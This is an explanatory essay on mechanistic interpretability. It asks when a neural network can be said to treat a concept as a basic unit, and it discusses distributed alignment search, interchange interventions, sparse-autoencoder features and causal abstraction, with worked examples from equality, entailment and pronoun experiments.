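# Rotated subspaces and privileged bases: when a neural network can be said to treat a concept as basic

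## What does it mean to call a concept basic for a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's outputs by examining the intermediate numbers it computes. Such an explanation has to divide the computation into parts, and researchers generally hope that these parts will stand for concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across different contexts. The colour red is an example, though a network may also hold concepts that people have no word for.

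Researchers sometimes find a concept in a network but not in any of the parts they expected to hold it. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to compare pairs of objects, and found that it computes whether two objects are equal as an intermediate step. No group of neurons that they tried represented this result cleanly. They found it only with distributed alignment search (DAS), an algorithm that learns new coordinates for the network's activations. They did not test dictionary features, the other popular kind of part, on this network. But in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares interpretability methods, DAS did best at locating intermediate variables, while dictionary features generally did no better than plain neurons. If neurons and dictionary features both fail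 to capture equality but a learned change of coordinates succeeds, is equality one of the network's basic units, or something the search constructed from them?

### Points, axes and rotations

At a given place in a neural network, each input produces a list of numbers called an activation. If the list has only two numbers, we can plot it as a point on a sheet of paper, with the first number across and the second up. The sheet is the activation space at that place, and each of its two original coordinates is a neuron. Real activation spaces have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, too many to draw, but two are enough to show the ideas that matter.

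A basis is a set of axes that gives every point its coordinates. Suppose the activations of two neurons are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point, (3, 4). If we turn both axes about the origin, keeping them perpendicular, until the first one passes through the point, the point stays where it is, 5 units from the origin, but its coordinates become (5, 0). This change of axes is a rotation. Multiplying the old coordinates by an orthogonal matrix gives the new ones, and multiplying the new ones by the matrix's inverse gives back the old ones, so no information is lost. The line through the origin and (3, 4) is a subspace, as are planes through the origin and their higher-dimensional counterparts in larger spaces. A point's position along the line is a weighted sum of both activations, 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so neither neuron alone gives it.

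Geiger and colleagues illustrate the matter with a network of exactly this size. It receives two inputs, p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to report whether both are true. Its two neurons take the values

h₁ = p cos 20° − q sin 20°

h₂ = p sin 20° + q cos 20°

and the network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. This happens only for the input (1, 1), where the sum comes to 0.08, so the network solves the task. Yet both neurons mix p with q. Turn the axes by 20 degrees to undo the mixing, and the first new coordinate is exactly p and the second exactly q.

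### Swapping part of an activation

Even if a coordinate equals p, the rest of the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. As an analogy, suppose a new worker in a restaurant kitchen suspects that the second line of an order slip specifies the drink. The worker replaces the second line of table four's slip with the one from table seven's. If table four then gets its own food with table seven's drink, the worker was right. If table four's dessert also changes, the line specifies more than the drink.

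The experimenter runs the network on a base input, replaces part of its activation with the value that the same part takes on a second input, called the source, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. The experimenter also makes the corresponding swap in a high-level causal model, a small program or diagram proposed as an account of how the network solves the task. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same answer.

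In the two-neuron network, whether an account passes the test depends on the choice of axes. The proposed account is that the network stores p and q separately and then combines them. If so, replacing p in the base input (0, 1) with p from the source input (1, 1) should change the answer from false to true. Swapping the first neuron gives the activation (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 0.26 below the threshold, so the answer stays false. Swapping the first rotated coordinate and then rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), and the answer becomes true. Someone who tested only the neurons would have wrongly rejected the account. Here we can read the right rotation off the weights, but nobody knew it beforehand for the equality network, so Geiger and colleagues needed an algorithm to search for it.

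### Neurons, dictionary features and rotated subspaces

Neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's units. They are already part of the network, there are finitely many of them, and an experimenter can test each in turn. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of candidate units, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, so no single label fits it. Neurons may still be suitable units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly a hundred neurons are enough to control whether the language model Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. These neurons are in the model's MLP layers, the parts of a transformer (the usual design for language models)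 that apply a non-linear function to each hidden neuron separately.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) typically reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates that the network's design makes special, whereas Mueller and colleagues apply it to every original coordinate. The wider usage has the advantage that it lets researchers use the word without first deciding which coordinates are special.

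Dictionary features answer to a different worry, that a network may hold more concepts than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can do this by placing concepts along directions that are almost, but not quite, perpendicular. To recover such directions, researchers train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation h as a sum

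h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where the directions d₁ to dₘ form a learned dictionary and all but a few of the coefficients z are zero for any one input. Each direction is a dictionary feature. The dictionary can be very large: Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions for one and the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. A rotation cannot produce a dictionary with more directions than there are neurons, because it only ever exchanges one full set of perpendicular axes for another of the same number.

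A rotated subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat region that becomes a block of coordinates once the axes are rotated. DAS looks for the rotation in which swapping that block acts like swapping one variable of the high-level causal model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that patching individual neurons often amounts to DAS without the rotation. Rotated subspaces are more general than neurons, but there are infinitely many of them, so nobody can try them all, and the search needs a definite hypothesis about which concept to look for. An SAE, by contrast, learns its dictionary without a target concept, and researchers interpret the results afterwards. This also makes DAS's win in *MIB* less impressive, since it was the only method there that learned from the high-level causal model, and the benchmark's own discussion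 calls the win unsurprising.

Settling on one of these candidates before looking at the network would be rash. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an analysis will fail if it makes wrong assumptions about a network's "basic representational and processing units." In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test, and they give a cautionary example from neuroscience. After excluding every prefrontal cortex cell that was selective on its own, experimenters could still tell what task an animal faced from the joint activity of many of the remaining cells.

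### Three senses of "basic"

A hypothesis about basic units is testable only if "basic" has a definite meaning, and the literature has not given it one. Mueller and colleagues complain that studies often leave their basic causal units undefined. The related word "feature" also lacks a fixed meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it used for neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and circuit components. Leask and colleagues come closest to a definition when they call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, but that standard applies to a whole set of units rather than to one concept. The classification below, which does not come from any of these works, separates three properties that a single concept may have or lack.

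A concept is *separately swappable* if an experimenter can replace its value without changing anything else the network represents. In the two-neuron network, p is separately swappable once the axes have been rotated.

A concept may be *indivisible*, meaning that the part of the activation that carries it does not split into parts that carry simpler concepts. Leask and colleagues use "atomic" in this sense. Indivisibility is harder to establish than swappability, because an experimenter can rule out only the divisions somebody has thought to try.

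A concept may also be called basic if it lies on a *privileged* axis, one that the network itself sets apart from all others. An axis can be privileged because of the architecture, as when a layer applies a function to each neuron separately, because of the course of training, or because of sparsity, when inputs can be described with few non-zero coordinates along such axes. An example from Elhage and colleagues shows why one might require a privileged axis. They note that "cat" and "car" look like two features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of features. If cat and car lie on perpendicular axes, rotating those axes by 45 degrees gives the second pair. Both pairs are perpendicular and can describe every point in the plane, so geometry gives no reason to prefer either. Sparsity favors the first pair, because a picture of a cat without a car needs one non-zero coordinate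 there and two in the second pair.

A concept can be separately swappable and still be divisible. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs from it in a single word (such as "taxi" instead of "car"). They found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word entails the second", in that every swap had the effect their high-level causal model predicted. But the same subspace split almost perfectly into one part for the identity of the first word and another for the identity of the second, so it stored the two words rather than the relation between them. A similar attempt to divide the equality relation in the smaller network failed.

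Dictionary features can fail in the same way. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions of an existing dictionary, and a feature for "Einstein" split into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Training for sparsity can make such compound features more likely. For example, a dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six directions, two of which are active for each coloured shape, or with nine directions, one for each combination, of which only one is active at a time. The second dictionary is sparser, even though its "blue square" feature consists of "blue" and "square".

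Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that an economical dictionary usually keeps concepts separate, even if they often occur together. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree" and save a word each time. But the first tree without a sidewalk would then need the clumsy description "sidewalktree, nosidewalk". They prove that, given enough variety in the inputs, the most economical dictionary is unique, and its entries can properly be called atoms. If they are right about real networks, sparse directions and indivisible concepts will often coincide, but that would be an empirical finding about those networks rather than a consequence of how the terms are defined.

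The variable p is separately swappable, and as a single true-or-false input it has nothing simpler inside it. It fails a different condition, because the two-neuron network applies no non-linear function to its hidden layer, so the architecture does not privilege the axis of p or any other axis.

### Three hypotheses about encoding

Which candidate unit looks natural depends a good deal on how one thinks networks store information in the first place. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, define three hypotheses on the subject:

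| Hypothesis | Where networks encode information | Candidate unit |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged bases | In the neurons, which form privileged bases | Neurons |
| Linear representation | In linear subspaces of the activation space | Rotated subspaces and dictionary features, with neurons as a special case |
| Non-linear representation | Possibly in arbitrary curved regions | None of the three in general |

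Dictionary features and rotated subspaces share a row because, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains, SAEs and DAS both measure a feature by projecting the activation onto a line. This description is slightly loose for SAEs, which pass the projection through a non-linear function before using it. Under the non-linear hypothesis, a concept may instead lie on a circle and be encoded by the angle, as the days of the week seem to be in some language models. To swap a concept, an experimenter converts activations into new coordinates with an invertible function called an alignment map. Swapping a concept that lies on a circle by itself may require a more flexible map than a rotation.

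Each hypothesis in the table is broader than the one above it. Sutter and colleagues describe most of the support for the privileged bases hypothesis as indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with single neurons, but they see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. All three hypotheses describe where information is located. They leave open whether a concept can be divided into simpler ones, since a line in activation space can represent "blue square" as readily as "blue".

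## How does distributed alignment search find a concept, and test whether it splits into simpler ones?

In the two-neuron network, a rotation has one angle. A rotation of 16 axes has 120 independent angles, and a rotation of 768 axes has nearly 300,000. Distributed alignment search sets these angles by gradient descent, the same procedure of small repeated corrections that trains the networks.

### The search step by step

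The experimenter first has to settle what to look for and where. This means choosing a high-level causal model with at least one intermediate variable, a layer of the network (in a language model, also a position in the text), and a number k, the size of the subspace that is to carry the variable. The search then repeats the following steps many times:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record their activations at the chosen layer, b and s.
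2. Multiply both activations by the current rotation matrix R.
3. Overwrite the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back with R⁻¹, and let the remaining layers compute an answer from it.
5. Make the corresponding swap in the causal model, and compare the two answers.
6. Adjust R slightly, so that the network gives the causal model's answer a higher probability.

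Steps 2 to 4 fit into one formula, which turns the two activations into a new one, h*:

h* = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ Rb + m ∘ Rs]

Here m is a list of k ones followed by zeros, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The ones mark the coordinates that come from the source. If the causal model has several variables, each has its own block of coordinates, and each block can come from a different source input.

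To adjust R, the search needs a measure of how badly the swaps are going. If y* is the causal model's answer after its own swap, and p(y* | h*) is the probability that the network gives to this answer when it continues from h*, the search minimises

Loss(R) = −Σ log p(y* | h*)

where the sum runs over all the pairs of base and source in the training data. IIA, the share of swaps after which the network answers y*, then grades the finished rotation.

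IIA alone could not guide the search, because it measures only whether answers are right or wrong, and a small rotation of the axes usually leaves it unchanged. The loss, however, falls with every small gain in the right answer's probability.

The search changes only the matrix R. The network's weights and the causal model stay fixed, so a swap can take effect only through layers that are already trained. Very wide layers, however, contain some accidental structure that the search can exploit even in untrained networks. R must also stay orthogonal, so the search can rotate the axes but not stretch them. Geiger and colleagues used rotations because nonlinear alignment maps are hard to find in practice and because the connections inside networks are linear.

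The formula allows k to be as large as the dimension of the entire activation. Overwriting the entire activation is whole-state patching, which makes the network answer as it would for the source. The causal model often predicts a different answer, because it changes one variable and leaves the others at their base values. A subspace that also carries other variables therefore scores worse on pairs in which base and source differ in several respects.

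An IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline, as the two-neuron network shows. Swapping its first neuron gives the wrong answer for the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), but the right answer for the other 15 possible pairs of base and source. The first neuron therefore has an IIA of 15/16, or 94%, even though it mixes p with q. A network that always answered "false" would reach 75%. Even a perfect IIA does not determine the axes exactly. Every angle from about 14 to 23 degrees gives the right answer on all 16 pairs, because the output only has to land on the correct side of zero.

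### Equality in a trained network

Geiger and colleagues first reported their experiments in 2023 and published them at the Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning in April 2024. The equality network receives four objects in two pairs and has to output "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, so AABB and ABCD are true and ABCC is false. Psychologists use this task to test whether children and animals can reason about relations. Each object is a random list of four numbers, so the network takes 16 numbers as input and passes them through three layers of 16 or 32 neurons each. The trained network made no mistakes, even on objects that were not in its training data.

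The main causal model computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then checks whether these two results agree. Suppose the base input is BBCD and the source input is ABCC. Each has exactly one matching pair, so the answer for both is "false". If we replace only the base's left equality value with the source's, both equality values are then false, and the predicted answer is "true". A swap that transfers no information would leave the base's answer, and one that transfers everything would produce the source's answer, so both would give "false" and fail the test.

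Two other causal models served as rivals. One has a variable for the left equality only, and the other merely stores the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step. The best IIA for each was as follows:

| Variable sought | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Best window of neurons, layer 1 | Nearest neuron match, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
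| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Guessing would score about 0.50, because the two answers are equally common. The DAS figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because they are the best of three runs, over all the layer widths and subspace sizes, and were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation. Sutter and colleagues later repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and tested the rotations on new swaps. They found the same pattern, with a large drop in the third layer, where the network may have already begun to merge the two equalities into a single answer.

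The last two columns give results for neurons, for comparison. A "window" is a run of neighbouring neurons, and Geiger and colleagues slid windows along the layer and kept the best. For the "nearest match", they started from the learned rotation and paired each rotated axis with the neuron that contributed most to it. This method also assigns neurons to variables, and it scored 0.73 against 0.60 for the windows, so the window search missed better groups. Testing all of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32 would take some 19 years by the paper's timings, whereas DAS needed about eight minutes. Sutter and colleagues chose neurons more carefully, adding at each step the one that most reduced the loss, and neurons still generally did worst. Some untried group of neurons might do better, but a group as good as the rotated subspaces seems unlikely.

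Equality takes up few dimensions. In the layers of 16 neurons, one rotated coordinate for each equality gives an IIA of 0.88, two give 0.97 and eight give 1.00. With eight each, the two subspaces fill the whole layer, so the perfect score shows that the layer divides into two halves, one for each equality. The 0.97 from two coordinates each is better evidence that equality itself needs few dimensions.

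In the equality network, unlike the two-neuron one, the original axes are special because every layer applies a ReLU to each neuron separately. A ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns the point (−1, 1) into (0, 1). Along axes turned by 45 degrees, the same point has the coordinates (0, 1.41), and a ReLU acting on those would change nothing. A lack of special axes therefore cannot explain why equality does not line up with individual neurons in this network.

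A network can also solve the task with equality on its native axes, although the trained network learned a different solution. In *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, Geiger sets the weights of a small ReLU network by hand so that the first four neurons of layer 1 handle the left pair and the other four handle the right pair. Each object in this version is represented by two numbers. The four neurons for a pair contain the differences between its two objects, with positive and negative differences on separate neurons, so all four are zero if the objects match. Swapping these neurons' values without any rotation gives an IIA of 1.00 on 2,048 swaps.

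### Looking inside the subspace

In their second experiment of 2023, Geiger and colleagues started with a version of BERT that others had trained to compare sentences, then trained it further on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. About half of these pairs contain a negation, which reverses the direction of entailment. For example, people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The causal model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether there is a negation.

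BERT computes 768 numbers for each position in the text, and reads its final answer from a marker at the start. Geiger and colleagues searched the activation at this marker in three of the twelve layers. In layer 9, with 256 rotated coordinates for each variable, IIA reached 1.00, while the nearest neuron match scored 0.51. As before, this is the best of three runs on training data. (The paper also lists scores for windows of neurons in BERT, but all nine are identical to those for the equality network, which looks like a copying error.)

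A second run of DAS, inside the subspace found by the first, showed that this subspace stores two words rather than their relation. Geiger and colleagues kept the network and the first rotation fixed and learned a second rotation of only the entailment coordinates. They trained this rotation so that half of those coordinates would encode a simpler variable, the identity of a word, and the training swaps exchanged that word instead of the relation.

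The second search succeeded, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98 depending on the size of the subspace. If the subspace encodes the two words, replacing all of it also changes the relation between them, even if the subspace has no separate representation of that relation.

They ran this check only in layer 9. In layer 11, the variable for entailment also reached 1.00 when they searched for it alone. BERT may have turned the two words into a genuine relation by that point, so whether a concept is divisible can depend on the layer.

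The same test had the opposite result on the equality network. Geiger and colleagues searched the subspace for the left equality for the identity of the first object, and the IIA was 0.50 or 0.51, no better than guessing. They conclude that the network has abstracted equality entirely from the objects and truly implements a symbolic algorithm.

I think this relies too heavily on the test. A failed split shows only that one kind of search did not find one particular set of parts, which is weaker evidence than a successful split, where the search produces parts that anyone can then swap.

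This failure was almost certain, because DAS had not found the identity of the first object even when it searched all of layer 1. In BERT, by contrast, a search of all of layer 9 had located the identity of a word with an IIA of 0.93 to 0.96. Perhaps the equality network discards the objects as soon as it has compared them, which would support the conclusion that equality is abstract. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment, IIA for the identity of the first object also stayed near 50%, even with non-linear maps. But further experiments suggested that the hidden layers do encode the object, and that the non-linear map had lacked the capacity to isolate it.

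DAS can also miss a subspace that exists. With eight coordinates in a layer of 16 neurons, the search for the left equality alone reached only 0.90. The search for both equalities reached 1.00 with eight coordinates each, and some of its swaps exchanged only the left equality. The description of the set-up implies that both searches ran on the same trained network. If so, the second rotation would have solved the first problem almost perfectly, but the first search failed to find it. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on where the rotation starts, so they ran each search three times.

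Even a flawless search would rule out only the parts it looked for. In the network that Geiger built by hand, the subspace for the left equality contains only differences between two objects. A difference isn't enough to recover either object, so a search for the first object's identity would fail there too. Yet the subspace splits easily into two pairs of neurons, one registering whether the objects agree in their first number and the other whether they agree in their second. Swapping either pair acts like swapping a variable in a finer causal model, where two objects match if both of their numbers match. Geiger and colleagues did not test the trained network for this kind of division, so their result supports only the claim that equality does not split, by rotation, into the identities of the objects.

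### From small networks to language models

In its original form, DAS leaves the subspace size k to the experimenter, who has to run a separate search for each size. This is feasible with 16 neurons but not with thousands. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, therefore introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. It replaces the ones and zeros of the list m with fractions. For a variable whose block runs from boundary c₁ to boundary c₂, the entry for the i-th rotated coordinate is

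mᵢ = σ((i − c₁)/β) · σ((c₂ − i)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Coordinates well inside the block have an mᵢ close to 1, and those well outside have one close to 0. Near a boundary, a coordinate with an mᵢ of 0.3 takes 30% of its value from the source and 70% from the base. Because nothing jumps, gradient descent can move the boundaries in the same way as it turns the axes. The number β, called the temperature, sets how blurred the boundaries are. It shrinks towards zero during training, and for the final test every mᵢ becomes exactly 0 or 1. If the block shrinks to nothing, the search has found no subspace for the variable at that place.

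Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it a price and told it to say yes only if the price lay between two amounts, which it did correctly 85% of the time. They compared four accounts of how the model does this. An account with one variable, for whether the price is above the lower limit, reached an IIA of 0.90, and an account with a variable for each limit reached 0.86. An account in which the model computes the midpoint of the range scored 0.70, and one in which it treats the range as a single unit scored 0.72. Random rotations give about 0.50 for the first two accounts and 0.60 for the other two, so the gap between the pairs widens when these baselines are subtracted. Where the search succeeded, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the activation space, or roughly 200 to 400 of 4,096 coordinates.

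These experiments also tested whether a rotation still works when the task changes, which the tables for the equality network do not cover. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for prices between $5.49 and $8.49 and reused it unchanged for prices between $2.51 and $5.51. IIA stayed at about 0.95. It was still 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". A subspace that carried particular prices or a tendency to say "yes" should not have kept working after both changes, so this is good evidence for a general variable. Wu and colleagues are more cautious about negative results, because a variable may be present in a highly non-linear form that the search cannot find, and because researchers can test only the causal models they think of.

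Researchers have since used DAS in many ways. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) looks for variables that represent numbers in small networks, and scores the rotations on held-out swaps. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) locates variables to predict how a language model will behave on unfamiliar kinds of input. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests whether models that compare quantities have separate variables for the difference in number and the difference in unit. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses DAS to measure how few dimensions are enough to flip a prediction.

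Work on grammar often uses the smallest possible subspace, a single line. The rotation then reduces to one direction a of length 1, and the formula for the swap becomes

h* = b + (a·s − a·b)a

where a·s and a·b are the positions of the source and the base along that direction. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) compares this version with ordinary activation patching, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies it at every layer of several multilingual models. The hypothesis is usually simpler here than in the equality experiment. Base and source are nearly identical sentences, and the swap only has to shift the prediction from one continuation to the other. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) trains each such intervention five times and adds a control with flipped labels,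 a precaution against learned directions whose effects owe more to the training than to the network.

A study of pronouns shows why it matters to check whether subspaces that DAS finds one at a time are separate. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave language models short texts in which, for example, a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. The model might retrieve the pronoun the text gave the technician, repeat the most recent one, or fall back on the stereotype that technicians are men. Using Boundless DAS, they found a subspace for each mechanism in all six models they searched, with IIAs between 0.60 and 1.00 at the best layers.

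Trinley and colleagues then froze the rotations and tried each one on data designed for the other mechanisms. The rotation for the most recent pronoun behaved differently from the other two, which were hard to tell apart. In OLMo-2 13B, for example, the rotation for the technician's own pronoun scored 0.54, 0.56 and 0.80 on the three datasets, and the rotation for the stereotype scored 0.54, 0.61 and 0.82. They conclude that the two behave as one overlapping subspace. They also report that a mixture of all three mechanisms accounts for 91 to 99.5% of the models' behaviour. That figure cannot show that the three subspaces are distinct, because they fitted the mixture to the results of whole-state patching, without any learned rotation.

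## Why might any clean causal subspace count as a basic unit?

In the equality network, swapping a rotated subspace has almost exactly the same effect as swapping a variable, and no group of neurons that anyone has tried matches the variable nearly as well. Some researchers and philosophers hold that the subspace is therefore a unit of the network, because it has its own causal role. On their view, the poor results with neurons show only that neurons were the wrong description to start from.

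### Concepts as patterns over many neurons

The idea is much older than DAS. Geiger and colleagues trace it to a 1986 chapter by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. In their summary, a distributed representation is a pattern formed by a weighted sum of single-neuron directions, and axes that do not line up with the neurons can make its structure visible.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argues that a network's concepts must be complex patterns over many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. Each unit does something very simple, such as adding up its weighted inputs and passing the sum through a fixed function. If each unit also stood for one everyday concept, the network could associate ideas with each other, but it could not answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. In one early model of English past tenses, for example,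 the verb "go" is a large pattern over features like "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

The patterns need not span the whole network. Hinton (1986) proposed separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, while two mental images would be two patterns in the same module. Researchers using DAS make a similar assumption when they look for a variable in one layer but allow it to be spread over all the neurons there.

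Smolensky only partly supports the permissive view. He thought that a complete and precise account of a network is generally possible only at the level of its units, and he rejected the idea that such networks merely implement symbolic programs. Geiger and colleagues conclude almost the opposite about the equality network, which they say differs from a symbolic algorithm only in its implementation. One small network cannot refute Smolensky, whose hypothesis was about human intuition. His position shows that someone can consistently accept that concepts are patterns and still regard the underlying units as more fundamental.

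### Why the choice of axes can look arbitrary

The permissive view needs a further argument, and the two-neuron network supplies a good one. Suppose an engineer rebuilds this network so that its hidden neurons hold p and q themselves, and changes the output rule from h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 to

1.28p + 0.60q − 1.8

Up to rounding, the rebuilt network computes the same number as the original for every input, including 0.08 for (1, 1), but p has its own neuron only in the rebuilt network. If a concept needed its own neuron to be basic, rebuilding the network would make p basic without changing the output. Geiger and colleagues therefore call the choice of axes in this network arbitrary, and the negative result from its neurons spurious.

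The argument works because the hidden layer has no non-linear function, so the engineer can undo the rotation in the next set of weights. The residual stream of a transformer can be rotated in a similar way. But rotating a layer of the equality network before its ReLU would generally change what the network computes, so a defender of rotated subspaces has to argue from their causal role instead.

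### What it takes to implement a computation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a general account of such roles. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one or more of these rules, for instance with a fixed value. The account relates the two models in two steps.

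The first step is a *translation*, an invertible function τ that converts the values of the network's variables into values of new variables. A rotation is a translation, and so are many stranger functions. The translated network, τ(L), contains the same information as the original network L, divided differently among its variables.

The second step is a *constructive abstraction*, which sorts variables into groups and ignores any left over. Each variable X of the high-level causal model H gets one group and a function that converts the group's values into a value of X. For example, in a smaller version of Geiger's hand-built network, the two neurons that hold the differences between the first two inputs form the group for the left equality, and the function checks whether their values are equal.

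The grouping must also be faithful under interventions. Let M be the model whose variables we are grouping, i an intervention on some of its groups, and ω(i) the corresponding intervention on H. If π converts all the groups at once, and Run gives the values that a model's variables end up with, then

π(Run(Mᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same outcome as summarising the model first and then intervening on the summary.

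Combining the two steps gives *abstraction-under-translation*. H is an abstraction-under-translation of L, relative to a class C of allowed translations, if H is a constructive abstraction of τ(L) for some τ in C. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that this is what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. In the two-neuron network, the translation is the 20-degree rotation, and each new coordinate forms its own group. DAS searches for the same relation, with C restricted to rotations of one layer.

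On this view, a basic unit is whatever corresponds to a variable of H in the translated network, and a neuron is the special case in which the translation changes nothing. The units are separate in that an experimenter can set one without changing the others, and can set two in either order with the same result. This definition suits philosophers who hold that explaining something means finding what would change it, because someone who can set the left equality at will and correctly predict the answer each time already has what these philosophers want from an explanation.

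The two-step account also continues an older debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a system implements a program whenever some mapping exists from its physical states to the program's states, claims of implementation are trivial. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those in the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard keep this requirement but don't require the parts to be separate before translation.

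### Does a rotated subspace represent anything?

A causal role is not obviously enough for a concept, because a concept is about something. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions from earlier work by Harding. A part R of a system represents a property P in a given task if

1. R carries information about P,
2. the system uses this information to perform the task, and
3. R can misrepresent P.

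There is good evidence that the subspace for the left equality meets the information and use conditions. If it carried no information about whether the source's left pair matches, swapping it could not change the answer in just the right cases, and if later layers ignored it, swapping it would change nothing. A high IIA on varied inputs is therefore evidence for both conditions, although a swap could also work through a route that the network does not use on ordinary inputs.

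A swap can make the subspace misrepresent the input, even though the equality network otherwise made no mistakes. When the base BBCD receives the left equality of ABCC, the subspace indicates that the left pair differs, although the pair is BB. The network then outputs "true", which is wrong for BBCD. Geiger, Harding and Icard use the same kind of case to show that a variable in the algorithm can misrepresent.

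Mistakes that a network makes without interference are harder to classify, because whether they count as misrepresentations can depend on the causal model used to describe the network. Suppose a network gives a wrong answer because one particular pair of different objects puts it into the state it normally enters for a match. If the model uses equality as its variable, the network seems to have misrepresented the objects as matching. A rival model could instead use a variable that is the same as equality except that it also counts this pair as a match. The rival fits the network perfectly, and under it the network has misrepresented nothing.

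Calling the state an error therefore requires preferring the less accurate account. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two possible reasons to prefer it. The network may belong to a larger system that treats the answer as a mistake and tends to correct it, or the simpler account may predict more. Both reasons are sensible, but swaps on the network alone cannot establish either. A rotated subspace or a neuron can meet all three conditions, but swaps do not settle which property it represents when two properties almost always coincide.

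The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggests that a set of points in the space of possible activations could serve as a representation. This works well for a rotated subspace, because no single neuron has to represent anything. If one coordinate of the subspace encodes equality, for example, all the points on one side of a threshold represent "match" and those on the other side represent "no match".

### Two circuits for the same task

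How far this view extends depends on the class C. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the problem with two small circuits that both solve the equality task. Their circuits use ones and zeros, but the algebra is easier with +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. If l is the left equality and r the right, the correct answer is the product lr, which is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they do not.

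The *pairwise circuit* computes l and r separately and then multiplies them. The *shortcut circuit* also has two intermediate values, but they are

d₁ = l

d₂ = lr

It computes d₂ directly from all four objects and copies it to the output. It stores l but never r, and nothing later in the circuit depends on l.

| Left pair | Right pair | d₁ | d₂ (the answer) | d₁d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | +1 | +1 | +1 |
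| Match | No match | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No match | Match | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| No match | No match | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The last column equals r in every row, because d₁d₂ = l·lr and l·l is always 1. Relabelling (d₁, d₂) as (d₁, d₁d₂) loses no information, since multiplying d₁d₂ by d₁ gives back d₂. The relabelling is therefore a translation, and it turns the shortcut circuit into the pairwise circuit. If C includes this translation, the shortcut circuit implements the pairwise algorithm, and r counts as one of its units even though the shortcut circuit never computes r.

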